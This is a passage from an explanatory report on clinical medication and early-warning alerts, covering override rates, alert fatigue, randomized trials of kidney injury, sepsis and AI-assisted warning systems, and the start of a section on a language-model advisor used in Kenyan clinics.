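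Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 medication alerts in outpatient care. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of them, or 52.6%. The researchers then checked 600 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 53% appropriate on average. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviews 23 studies and groups their results by alert type. The table shows six of the eight types.

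| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85.0% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they wrongly overrode about 6% of allergy alerts and 69% of kidney alerts. A manager who saw only the override rates would miss this difference.

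Other research suggests that clinicians are usually right to override allergy alerts. PSNet (2019), a US government website on patient safety, summarizes a study of more than 150,000 of these alerts. Clinicians overrode 81% of them for hospital patients and 77% for outpatients, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate. Clinicians often said they overrode an alert because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction.

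Overrides are hard to count accurately. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied passive alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. Using the system's logs, the group had earlier found an override rate of 61.9%. This time they also read patients' records, and counted an override whenever a doctor dropped a drug after an alert but prescribed it again for the same patient within 48 hours. The override rate was 92.9%.

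Some of that increase has other causes. Park and colleagues sampled from 20 alerts that doctors overrode often, and the hospital had changed the drug database behind its alerts. But when the researchers read the records for the 182 sampled alerts logged as heeded, they found that at least 155 were overrides. Logs can also be wrong in the other direction. Hussain and colleagues found that some prescribers dismiss an alert and then change the order anyway.

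### Judging whether an override was right

The share of overrides judged inappropriate varies even more than the override rate. It ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed.

The share of overrides judged appropriate varies widely between studies, even for alerts about kidney function alone. Becker's Hospital Review reports on a later study by Nanji and colleagues at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where reviewers judged only 2.2% of kidney-related overrides appropriate. In an intensive care study from the 2020 review, the figure was 87.5%. Doctors may have good reasons to depart from standard doses for intensive care patients, but each research team also developed its own criteria for an appropriate override, which may explain some of the difference.

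Within most studies, reviewers agreed closely. The 2020 review found values of kappa, a measure of agreement, between 0.79 and 0.97. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. But reviewers who share a checklist can agree with each other and still disagree with a team at another hospital. Park and colleagues got much lower values, 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant to the patient and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded correctly. The passive alerts in their study did not ask doctors for a reason, which made some responses hard to judge.

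Asking clinicians why they override alerts does not always help. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) collected the reasons that clinicians could choose from at 10 American sites. The sites offered 177 different reasons in total, between 3 and 100 each, and many had nothing to do with drug interactions.

One of the most common choices is "will monitor." A doctor who picks it for the patient on warfarin may have planned extra blood tests, or may have clicked the first option that closed the window. To find out, someone has to check whether the tests took place.

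Even clinicians who override the most alerts are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant warnings had already been screened out. The researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other 158 overrides put patients at risk of harm, including sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart.

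### Same override rate, opposite safety records

Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 point to a real error. Doctors at both clinics override 900.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts heeded | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| False alerts heeded | 10 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 98.9% | 90% |
| Real errors left in place | 10 | 90 |

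A high share of appropriate overrides is weak evidence of good judgment. The doctors at Clinic A can tell which alerts matter. Those at Clinic B follow one alert in ten, whether or not it is correct, and leave nine times as many errors in place as those at Clinic A. Yet 90% of Clinic B's overrides are appropriate, because most of the alerts are false and dismissing a false alert is correct even if the doctor hasn't read it.

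Unread alerts are common. In the survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them, although 76% found alerts helpful.

A 90% override rate does not prove that the alerts are poor, either. With the first set of figures in the earlier cost-benefit example, an alert was worth sending if it had more than about a 6% chance of being correct. If each of these 1,000 alerts had a 10% chance, all of them would be worth sending, even though doctors who never made a mistake would override about 900. One clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said, "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable."

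The Seoul emergency department falls between the two clinics. Reviewers judged only 28 of the 382 sampled alerts relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, and 340 of those overrides (96%) were appropriate. But in the other 15 cases, doctors overrode relevant alerts, more than half of the 28.

The doctors still did better than chance. They heeded 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, when choosing at random at their overall rate of about 7% would have led them to heed about two. This may overstate their judgment, because Park and colleagues decided whether an alert was relevant partly by whether it had helped the doctor with the order.

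### Evidence for and against fatigue

Doctors could dismiss relevant alerts because they are tired of alerts, because they misjudge the risk, or because the alerts are unclear. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two theories of how fatigue might arise, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City.

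The first theory is that clinicians are overloaded and cannot sort the important alerts from the rest. If so, acceptance should fall when they have more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. The second theory is that clinicians become desensitized. If so, acceptance of a new alert should start high and fall over the following months.

The records covered about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians with more patients or visits accepted alerts about as often as their colleagues. But clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year.

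Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization, but they could follow only six new reminders for long enough to check. Responses to just one of these peaked early and then fell. It was a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. However, they cite an earlier study in which clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

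Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode 99.9% of its repeats. This fits the overload theory, but it fits good judgment equally well. A doctor who has already decided that a patient needs two interacting drugs, and has arranged the blood tests, learns nothing from the same alert at the next renewal. The study covered more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand, so the researchers do not know how many of the overrides were mistakes.

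Override rates also depend on who receives the alerts. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about four times as often as physicians in the same network, though both groups accepted fewer than 1%. The difference remained after Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how complicated each clinician's patients were. They suggest that nurse practitioners may rely on the alerts more because they have less training in pharmacology.

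*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found a pattern similar to the one for reminders. Prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts about kidney function overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for other prescribers. Fatigue could explain the difference, but so could expertise, because a doctor who treats many patients with kidney disease will get more of these alerts and may need them less.

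Comparing override rates across types of alert is another way to test for alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026) that tired clinicians would override all types at similar rates. In Nanji's outpatient study, clinicians overrode 29% of duplicate-drug alerts but 78% of kidney alerts. Drug-interaction alerts had among the most inappropriate overrides, though not the highest override rate. Ray and colleagues think that clinicians may have underestimated the danger of interactions, or that the alerts may have been badly designed. If so, the hospital should make the severity clearer. Showing fewer interaction alerts might not help, and could remove some that patients need.

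This test cannot rule out fatigue, because people can tire of one type of alert and keep reading another. A doctor who has seen hundreds of pointless allergy warnings may recognize the next one by its color and dismiss it without reading it, but still read a warning about a duplicate drug.

Hospitals can also test alerts by removing them. The hospital in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This suggests that those alerts did little good. To show that they also caused fatigue, the hospital would have to find that doctors responded better to the correct alerts that remained.

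A fall in the override rate does not by itself show that people are responding to alerts differently. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86% after irrelevant alerts were removed. Suppose the pharmacists got 100 alerts a day and overrode 93. If the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without treating any alert differently.

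Clinicians sometimes give reasons other than fatigue for ignoring alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some said they felt less fatigue from alerts that were not useful. One said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there." *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine studies of family doctors, found complaints about the alerts' accuracy and their failure to account for the patient's circumstances, as well as about their number.

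### Crying wolf

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other causes, because the researchers decide which alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, responding to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

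This is called probability matching and is usually a poor strategy. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts, 25 of them correct, and cannot check which. By the earlier figures, overriding a correct alert causes 1,000 units of harm and following a false one causes 200.

| What the doctor does | Harm from correct alerts overridden | Harm from false alerts followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heeds every alert | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
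| Heeds a quarter at random | 18,750 | 3,750 | 22,500 |
| Overrides every alert | 25,000 | 0 | 25,000 |

Matching leads to 50% more harm than heeding every alert. The doctors at Clinic B were also matching, since 10% of their alerts were correct and they heeded 10%. They could have done this without being tired, just by learning how often the alerts were right and heeding that share.

People respond to alarms more accurately when they can check them. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose system was prone to false alarms could check the gauge, and they reported a failure after 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. If they had matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, both figures would have been about 56%.

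An override log would have shown these students heeding almost every correct alert, but not how much the false alarms slowed them down. The hospital equivalent would be a doctor who responds correctly to alerts but spends so long checking them that other patients wait.

Experienced professionals do not always respond to false alarms as students do. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond late, and aircraft did not lose safe separation more often.

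Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which may explain why false alerts did so little damage. Someone already watching the aircraft depends less on the alert. The result may not carry over to prescribing, because a doctor who has overlooked a patient's warfarin depends completely on the alert.

These early responses also make it harder to measure how many alerts are useful. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts at centers handling high-altitude traffic were nuisances. Their estimate relied partly on how often and when controllers responded. If a controller had already dealt with a real conflict and didn't respond again, the alert could look like a nuisance. Similarly, a doctor who has already ordered blood tests may seem to ignore an alert that recommends them.

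### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers have written about alert fatigue for years without agreeing on how to measure it. Ray and colleagues checked whether 22 systematic reviews of alerts for clinicians gave an operational definition of fatigue, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether it is present. Only one did, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

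Ray and colleagues propose to measure fatigue as a fall in the rate of appropriate responses. Depending on the patient, the appropriate response may be to heed an alert or to override it. The fall must be statistically significant, last for some time and start from an established baseline. Researchers must also allow for other influences, such as a busy winter. Nobody has validated this measure yet. Ray and colleagues suggest doing so by testing whether the falls coincide with more alerts, less relevant alerts, and signs of overload or distrust.

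The measure has the advantage of treating fatigue as a change in how people respond, so a doctor who has always ignored a useless alert would not count as fatigued. But it is hard to use in the many hospitals that have had alerts for years and have no record of how staff responded at the start. These hospitals could still measure a baseline for newly hired doctors or new alerts.

A more serious problem is that when most alerts are false, the proposed measure can stay high even if doctors become so fatigued that they stop reading them. In the Seoul study, doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of alerts. If they had dismissed all 382 without reading them, they would have scored 92.7%, because 354 were irrelevant.

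Researchers can avoid this by measuring responses to correct alerts separately. In Seoul, doctors heeded 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, or 46%. If they had been completely fatigued by alerts, they would have heeded none. Researchers could also measure how often doctors follow false alerts, to see whether they are becoming too willing to do so.

### What an override report should contain

A hospital that wants to learn from its overrides needs more than a monthly percentage. A useful report would include:

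- The definition of an override, and whether the count comes from clicks in the alert or from the orders that doctors finally placed.
- Separate figures for each type and severity of alert, for first alerts and repeats, and for each clinical role.
- Expert review of a random sample of both overridden and heeded alerts. The reviewers should judge whether each alert was correct before they learn what the doctor did.
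- The share of correct alerts that doctors heeded, the share of false alerts they followed, and how closely the reviewers agreed.
- A check of what happened next, such as whether a doctor who chose "will monitor" ordered the tests, and whether the patient came to harm.
- Trends over time for the same set of alerts, so that adding or removing alerts does not change the result.
- An estimate of the errors that drew no alert, from a review of orders on which the system stayed silent.

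Override rates don't include errors that drew no alert. Dixon and colleagues point out that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until later, if at all. A hospital could lower its override rate by removing alerts and never find out that some of them had prevented harm.

Expert review takes the most work. Park and colleagues had three clinicians review 382 cases, and only 28 of the alerts were relevant. If those 28 were a random sample of relevant alerts, the true share that doctors override could be from about 36% to 70%. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points, reviewers would need almost 100 relevant alerts, which at that rate means reading about 1,300 cases. A hospital could reduce the work by reviewing more of the alerts most likely to be correct and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It could also start with the few types of alert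 for which a wrong override would do the most harm.

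## Whether hospital alerts improve patients' outcomes

An alert may not help the patient even when reviewers agree that the doctor was right to follow it. The treatment may not work, or the doctor may have been about to give it anyway. To find out whether an alert helps, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians saw it with similar patients whose clinicians did not.

Randomized trials are the best way to test whether hospital alerts improve patients' outcomes. In several of the trials below, the software checked every patient for the same problem, and random assignment determined whether it displayed an alert or only logged one, as in shadow mode.

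### Alerts about kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, and they are nearly ten times as likely to die in the hospital as other patients. It has no obvious symptoms, so clinicians often miss it. But software can easily detect it from blood tests for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter less. Many hospitals therefore adopted automatic alerts, and England's National Health Service began requiring them in 2015.

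The kidney specialist Perry Wilson led three randomized trials of such alerts. The first, reported in *Automated, electronic alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Shashaty and colleagues, 2015), included 2,393 patients at a Philadelphia hospital. For half of them, the system texted the responsible clinician and the unit's pharmacist. A week later, the two groups did not differ on a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis (filtering the blood by machine) and death. In the alert group, 5.9% had died, compared with 5.1% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

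The alert hardly changed what clinicians did. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of kidney alerts, reports that clinicians called in kidney specialists, prescribed drugs that can harm the kidneys and repeated blood tests about as often in both groups. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether patients would have benefited if clinicians had acted. In Medical Xpress' *Electronic alerts may do more harm than good for kidney patients* (2015), Wilson said the researchers had given clinicians the tool and "didn't teach them how to use it."

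In the second trial, ELAIA-1, Wilson's group used an alert that was harder to miss. The trial randomized 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*). A pop-up appeared whenever anyone who could place orders opened the patient's record. It offered a set of suggested tests and stopped appearing for 48 hours once the clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis.

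The alerts were almost always correct. Laboratory errors caused only 11 of the 6,030 patients to be wrongly identified as having kidney injury. Clinicians responded a little to the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.8% of the others, and recorded the diagnosis for 70%, compared with 63%. But within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the others.

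Results differed between hospitals. At the two that did not train doctors, patients were more likely to die if their clinicians saw the alerts.

| Hospitals | Deaths within 14 days, with alerts | Deaths within 14 days, without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| Four teaching | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

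A gap as large as the one at the non-teaching hospitals would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003), and it shrank only partly when the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. The group without alerts does not seem to have had unusually few deaths, because 8.6% of similar patients at these hospitals had died in the two years before the trial.

However, the researchers had planned only to compare hospitals, and grouped them into teaching and non-teaching after seeing the results. The alert group had about 27 more deaths than expected at the non-teaching hospitals and about 27 fewer at the teaching hospitals. The lower number at the teaching hospitals could easily be due to chance, and so could some of the excess at the non-teaching hospitals.

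Nobody knows how the alerts could have caused deaths. Wilson and colleagues found that extra fluids, the type of clinician and the number of other alerts did not explain the pattern. They suggest that the alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important problems or pressed them into unnecessary treatment, and that larger hospitals may have had better safeguards against mistakes. They treat the finding as a reason for further research rather than proof of harm. But they had run the trial without patients' consent because everyone assumed the alerts carried minimal risk, and they concluded that this assumption was wrong.

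### Alerts that named a drug

An alert that only reports kidney injury leaves the clinician to work out what to do. The third trial, ELAIA-2, tested a more specific alert (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). The trial enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking certain painkillers, blood pressure drugs or acid-reducing drugs, all of which may affect the kidneys. The alert popped up when a clinician opened the ordering screen, where they could stop a drug at once. It listed the drugs and prompted the clinician to consider whether the patient needed them.

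Within a day, clinicians had stopped at least one of these drugs for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% of the other patients. Death, dialysis or worsening kidney injury followed in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the others. That difference favors the alert but could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The alert would have had to be implausibly effective for the trial to show a clear benefit. The trial was sized to detect a fall in bad outcomes from 18.2% to 14.6%, or 3.6 patients in every 100. But the alert led clinicians to stop a drug for only about five more patients in every 100. If the alert could help only in this way, stopping the drug would have had to prevent a bad outcome in about 70% of those patients.

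The three types of drug show different ways an alert can fail. Guidelines firmly recommend stopping the painkillers, but clinicians stopped them for 79% of patients even without an alert, which left little room for improvement. The alert had more effect on the blood pressure drugs, which clinicians stopped for 71% of patients with an alert and 62% without one. But patients did no better with the alert, and experts disagree about whether stopping these drugs helps.

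Patients on acid-reducing drugs seemed to benefit from the alert. Among them, 27% of those in the alert group had bad outcomes, compared with 31% of the others. But stopping the drugs accounted for only about a tenth of the estimated benefit. The alert may have improved their care in other ways, or the result may be due to chance.

ELAIA-2 could not test whether the deaths at non-teaching hospitals would recur. The researchers asked to include those hospitals, but the ethics board refused, even though early results from the teaching hospitals showed no sign of harm.

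### When clinicians acted and patients did not benefit

A trial in Nanjing, China, is a better test of whether acting on an alert helps, because clinicians there changed their care a lot. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, analyzed 2,208 patients who developed kidney injury in a large teaching hospital. The system sent up to three messages per patient to clinicians' phones. Each message contained the test result, general advice such as stopping unnecessary drugs that harm the kidneys, and a number to call for a specialist.

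| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| New intravenous fluids within two days | 82.6% | 61.8% |
| Urine test within two days | 36.2% | 13.0% |
| Given the painkillers within three days | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Kidney injury recorded at discharge | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Dialysis in the hospital | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Death within 28 days | 35.6% | 34.0% |

The first four differences are too large to be chance, but the last two could be. Kidney function over the following week was also about the same in both groups. Among surgical patients in intensive care, those in the alert group were more likely to need dialysis. Li and colleagues suggest that extra fluids may have contributed, but they looked at many subgroups, so the difference could be chance. They also had to exclude about half of the patients the system had randomized, because it could not reliably identify eligible patients.

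If Li and colleagues had measured only how clinicians responded, the alert would have looked like a clear success. The trial in Kenyan clinics showed a similar gap between the care clinicians gave and their patients' outcomes.

The earlier cost-benefit rule helps explain these results. The alerts were almost always correct, and in Nanjing they changed several kinds of care, but L, the harm that heeding an alert prevents, was probably small. Kidney injury has many causes and no treatment that works for all of them, so a correct alert can still leave clinicians with nothing effective to do.

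*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Six were randomized, including those by Wilson and Li. The estimated risk of death was 4% lower with alerts, but the plausible range ran from 11% lower to 3% higher. Chen and colleagues concluded that the alerts were unlikely to reduce deaths by 10% or more.

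The alerts were also associated with 16% more dialysis, though the evidence was of very low certainty. Some of those patients may have needed dialysis and received it sooner. But as Wilson told Medical Xpress after the first trial, "more treatment is not necessarily better." The combined studies showed a 9% lower risk that kidney injury would get worse, but none of the three randomized trials that contributed to this estimate found a significant difference.

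### Three trials that found fewer deaths

Some alerts warn that a patient is getting worse, without naming a cause. Nurses often notice the decline first, and respond by checking the patient more often and writing more notes. A system called CONCERN uses machine learning to look for these patterns in the records. Every hour, it updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. All the nurses, doctors and other prescribers on the team can see the icon and click on it for details, but it never interrupts them. Sarah Rossetti, who led the research, describes the system as "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team" in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

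Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to show the icon or not. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and was published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 36% lower with the icon. Patients in units with the icon also had shorter stays and slightly less sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were 25% more likely to be moved unexpectedly to intensive care, perhaps because staff recognized their decline sooner.

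The effect on deaths may be smaller than it looks. The 2024 version of the paper counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so someone who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. Teams with the icon transferred more patients, so this rule could have left out more of their patients' deaths.

The extra transfers probably do not explain the whole result. The group with the icon had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. At the other group's rates, it would have had about 133 more deaths but only 58 fewer transfers. The trial also excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, including some who received those orders during their stay. If the icon prompted earlier conversations about resuscitation, more of the sickest patients would have been excluded from that group, which would have lowered its death count. Counting all deaths, including those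 after a transfer or a do-not-resuscitate order, would be a better test.

The second trial, SCREEN, tested sepsis alerts on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. According to Critical Care Reviews, which appraises medical trials, the system alerted nurses and physicians if a patient showed at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. It then prompted them to examine the patient and consider tests, fluids and antibiotics. All wards began with silent alerts and switched to visible ones in random order (a stepped-wedge design).

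In a stepped-wedge trial of 60,055 patients from 2019 to 2021, 3.2% of patients with visible alerts died in the hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those with silent alerts. After adjustment, however, the estimated risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts, which implies that about 3.7% of the patients who had them would have died without them. The adjustment matters because more of the patients with visible alerts come late in a stepped-wedge trial, and this one ran during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 12% of patients with visible alerts arrived with COVID-19, compared with 5% of the others.

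Adjusting for time is the right way to analyze such a trial, but the whole benefit here depends on that adjustment. If it did not accurately account for the effects of the pandemic, the true benefit could be smaller or absent. Patients with visible alerts also needed more emergency resuscitation and new dialysis, and had more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment, but they needed fewer drugs to raise their blood pressure.

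The third trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), tested an AI that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. The AI sent physicians a report and warned them about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The estimated reduction in risk was 17%, with a plausible range of 1% to 30%.

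Most of the benefit was among patients whose electrocardiograms the AI rated high-risk, as would be expected if the warnings caused it. These patients had a 31% lower risk of death and received more intensive care than similar patients in the other group, but the researchers do not know exactly how the warnings reduced deaths. They also report 93% fewer deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients, with a plausible range from 44% to 99%. Such a wide range suggests that this figure is based on very few deaths.

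### Why observational studies can mislead

Many studies compare patients before and after a hospital introduces an alert, and they often find large benefits. In *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, the share of patients with kidney injury who died within 30 days fell from 36.7% to 30.5%. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* describes a similar study from July 2026. Eleven hospitals began using software that recalculates patients' risk every 15 minutes and alerts an emergency team when the risk is highest. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

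Other things may change when a hospital introduces an alert. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* (Sykes, Nipah and colleagues, 2017) describes a British hospital that introduced kidney alerts, a treatment checklist and staff training together. Over six months, 30-day survival rose from 76.3% to 80.5%. The lead researcher, Selby, later tested the same combination in a randomized stepped-wedge trial covering 24,059 episodes of kidney injury. It shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths.

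A before-and-after study can also wrongly make an alert look dangerous. Before ELAIA-2 began, 16.8% of similar patients had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. During the trial, which took place in the pandemic, the figure was 23.1% in the alert group, but it was even higher (25.3%) in the group without the alert.

TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, shows a note in the corner of the screen with the reasons for the alert and lets clinicians keep working. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports that about 2,000 clinicians at five hospitals used it over two years, in more than 760,000 patient encounters. They evaluated 89% of its alerts, and the article credits the system with cutting sepsis deaths by 18%.

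But the researchers compared patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert quickly with patients whose clinicians confirmed it later or not at all. They did not randomly choose which patients' clinicians would see alerts, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected survival.

Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert. Half have typical symptoms, and 10% of them die. The other half have several illnesses that make sepsis hard to recognize, and 20% of them die. Clinicians quickly confirm 70% of the typical cases and 40% of the complicated ones. Suppose also that quick confirmation helps no one.

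| | Confirmed quickly | Confirmed late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cases | 350 (35 die) | 150 (15 die) |
| Complicated cases | 200 (40 die) | 300 (60 die) |
| All cases | 550 (75 die) | 450 (75 die) |
| Death rate | 13.6% | 16.7% |

The death rate is 18% lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly, even though the speed of confirmation had no effect on deaths. Staffing could also produce a gap like this, because a nurse on an overloaded ward may be late both to confirm the alert and to notice other problems. Comparing quick and slow confirmations can also hide a real benefit of speed, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who are closest to death.

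Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion or how busy the ward was. This comparison also leaves out any effect of false alarms on everyone else. TREWS may well save lives, since early treatment matters in sepsis, but a trial that randomized wards or patients would be a much better test.

### What might explain the different results

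| Trial | What the system detected | Who received the warning | Form | Deaths with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 2015 | Kidney injury | Clinician and pharmacist | Text message | 5.9% and 5.1% |
| ELAIA-1 | Kidney injury | Anyone who could place orders | Pop-up | 8.9% and 8.9% |
| ELAIA-2 | Kidney injury and drugs that may worsen it | Anyone who could place orders | Pop-up | 10.0% and 11.2% |
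| Nanjing | Kidney injury | Clinicians | Phone message | 35.6% and 34.0% |
| CONCERN | Signs of nurses' concern | The whole team | Colored icon | 0.55% and 0.95% |
| SCREEN | Possible sepsis | Nurses and physicians | Alert with prompts | 3.2% and 3.1% (15% lower risk after adjustment) |
| Electrocardiogram trial | High risk of death | Physicians | Report and warning message | 3.6% and 4.3% |

Comparisons between these trials can only suggest explanations. The trials differed in many ways, including their patients, hospitals and length of follow-up, and seven are too few to separate the possible causes.

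Trial size may explain some of the contrast. The results of ELAIA-1 were compatible with anything from 1.7 fewer to 1.1 more deaths per 100 patients. A 15% reduction, as in SCREEN, would have meant about 1.3 fewer, so ELAIA-1 may have been too small to detect it, but its results rule out a 36% reduction like the one in CONCERN. The combined kidney studies make even a 15% reduction unlikely, so trial size alone probably does not explain the difference.

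Whether clinicians can respond effectively may matter more. Doctors can treat sepsis with antibiotics and move a declining patient to intensive care, but kidney injury has no comparable general treatment. Use of intensive care increased in both CONCERN and the electrocardiogram trial, which fits this explanation. However, it did not clearly increase in SCREEN, and neither CONCERN nor the electrocardiogram AI told clinicians which treatment to give.

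The warnings may also have differed in how much new information they gave. In ELAIA-1, clinicians recorded kidney injury for 63% of patients without alerts and retested creatinine within about a day for 85%, so many evidently already knew about the problem. With CONCERN, nurses had already noticed something was wrong, but the icon alerted colleagues who might not have known. However, telling clinicians something new did not improve outcomes in Nanjing, where they recorded kidney injury for only 27% of patients without alerts.

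The results don't vary consistently with who receives the warning. Nurses were among the recipients in CONCERN and SCREEN, whereas ELAIA-1 alerted neither nurses nor pharmacists. But the Philadelphia alert went to pharmacists without any benefit, and the electrocardiogram warnings went only to physicians and still seemed to help.

Alerts might work better if hospitals sent them only for the patients most likely to benefit, which would be a form of selective advising. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a later analysis of the Philadelphia trial that suggested older patients, women and people with lower creatinine before the injury might benefit most. But in ELAIA-1, a later trial, the alert's effect was much the same across age, sex and earlier creatinine levels, so that trial gave no evidence that choosing patients this way would help.

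These trials do not show whether a quiet icon works better than a pop-up. CONCERN, which used an icon, reduced deaths, while the ELAIA pop-ups did not. That difference would fit the worry that interruptions distract people from their work. But the systems detected different problems, and the text messages in Philadelphia did not help either, although they were not pop-ups. To isolate the effect of interrupting, a hospital would have to give everyone the same warning about the same problem and randomly assign who sees it as a pop-up and who sees it as an icon.

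## An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Most alerts in those hospital trials each checked for one kind of problem. A language model can read a clinician's notes about any patient and comment on whatever seems wrong, so it has many more chances to help and to interrupt. AI Consult, the advisor in the Kenyan clinics, has commented on notes in live care since 2024.

Penda Health, which built AI Consult, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how one clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, examined a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow box appeared on her screen with a prompt to check his heart, because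 his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

### From a button to background checks

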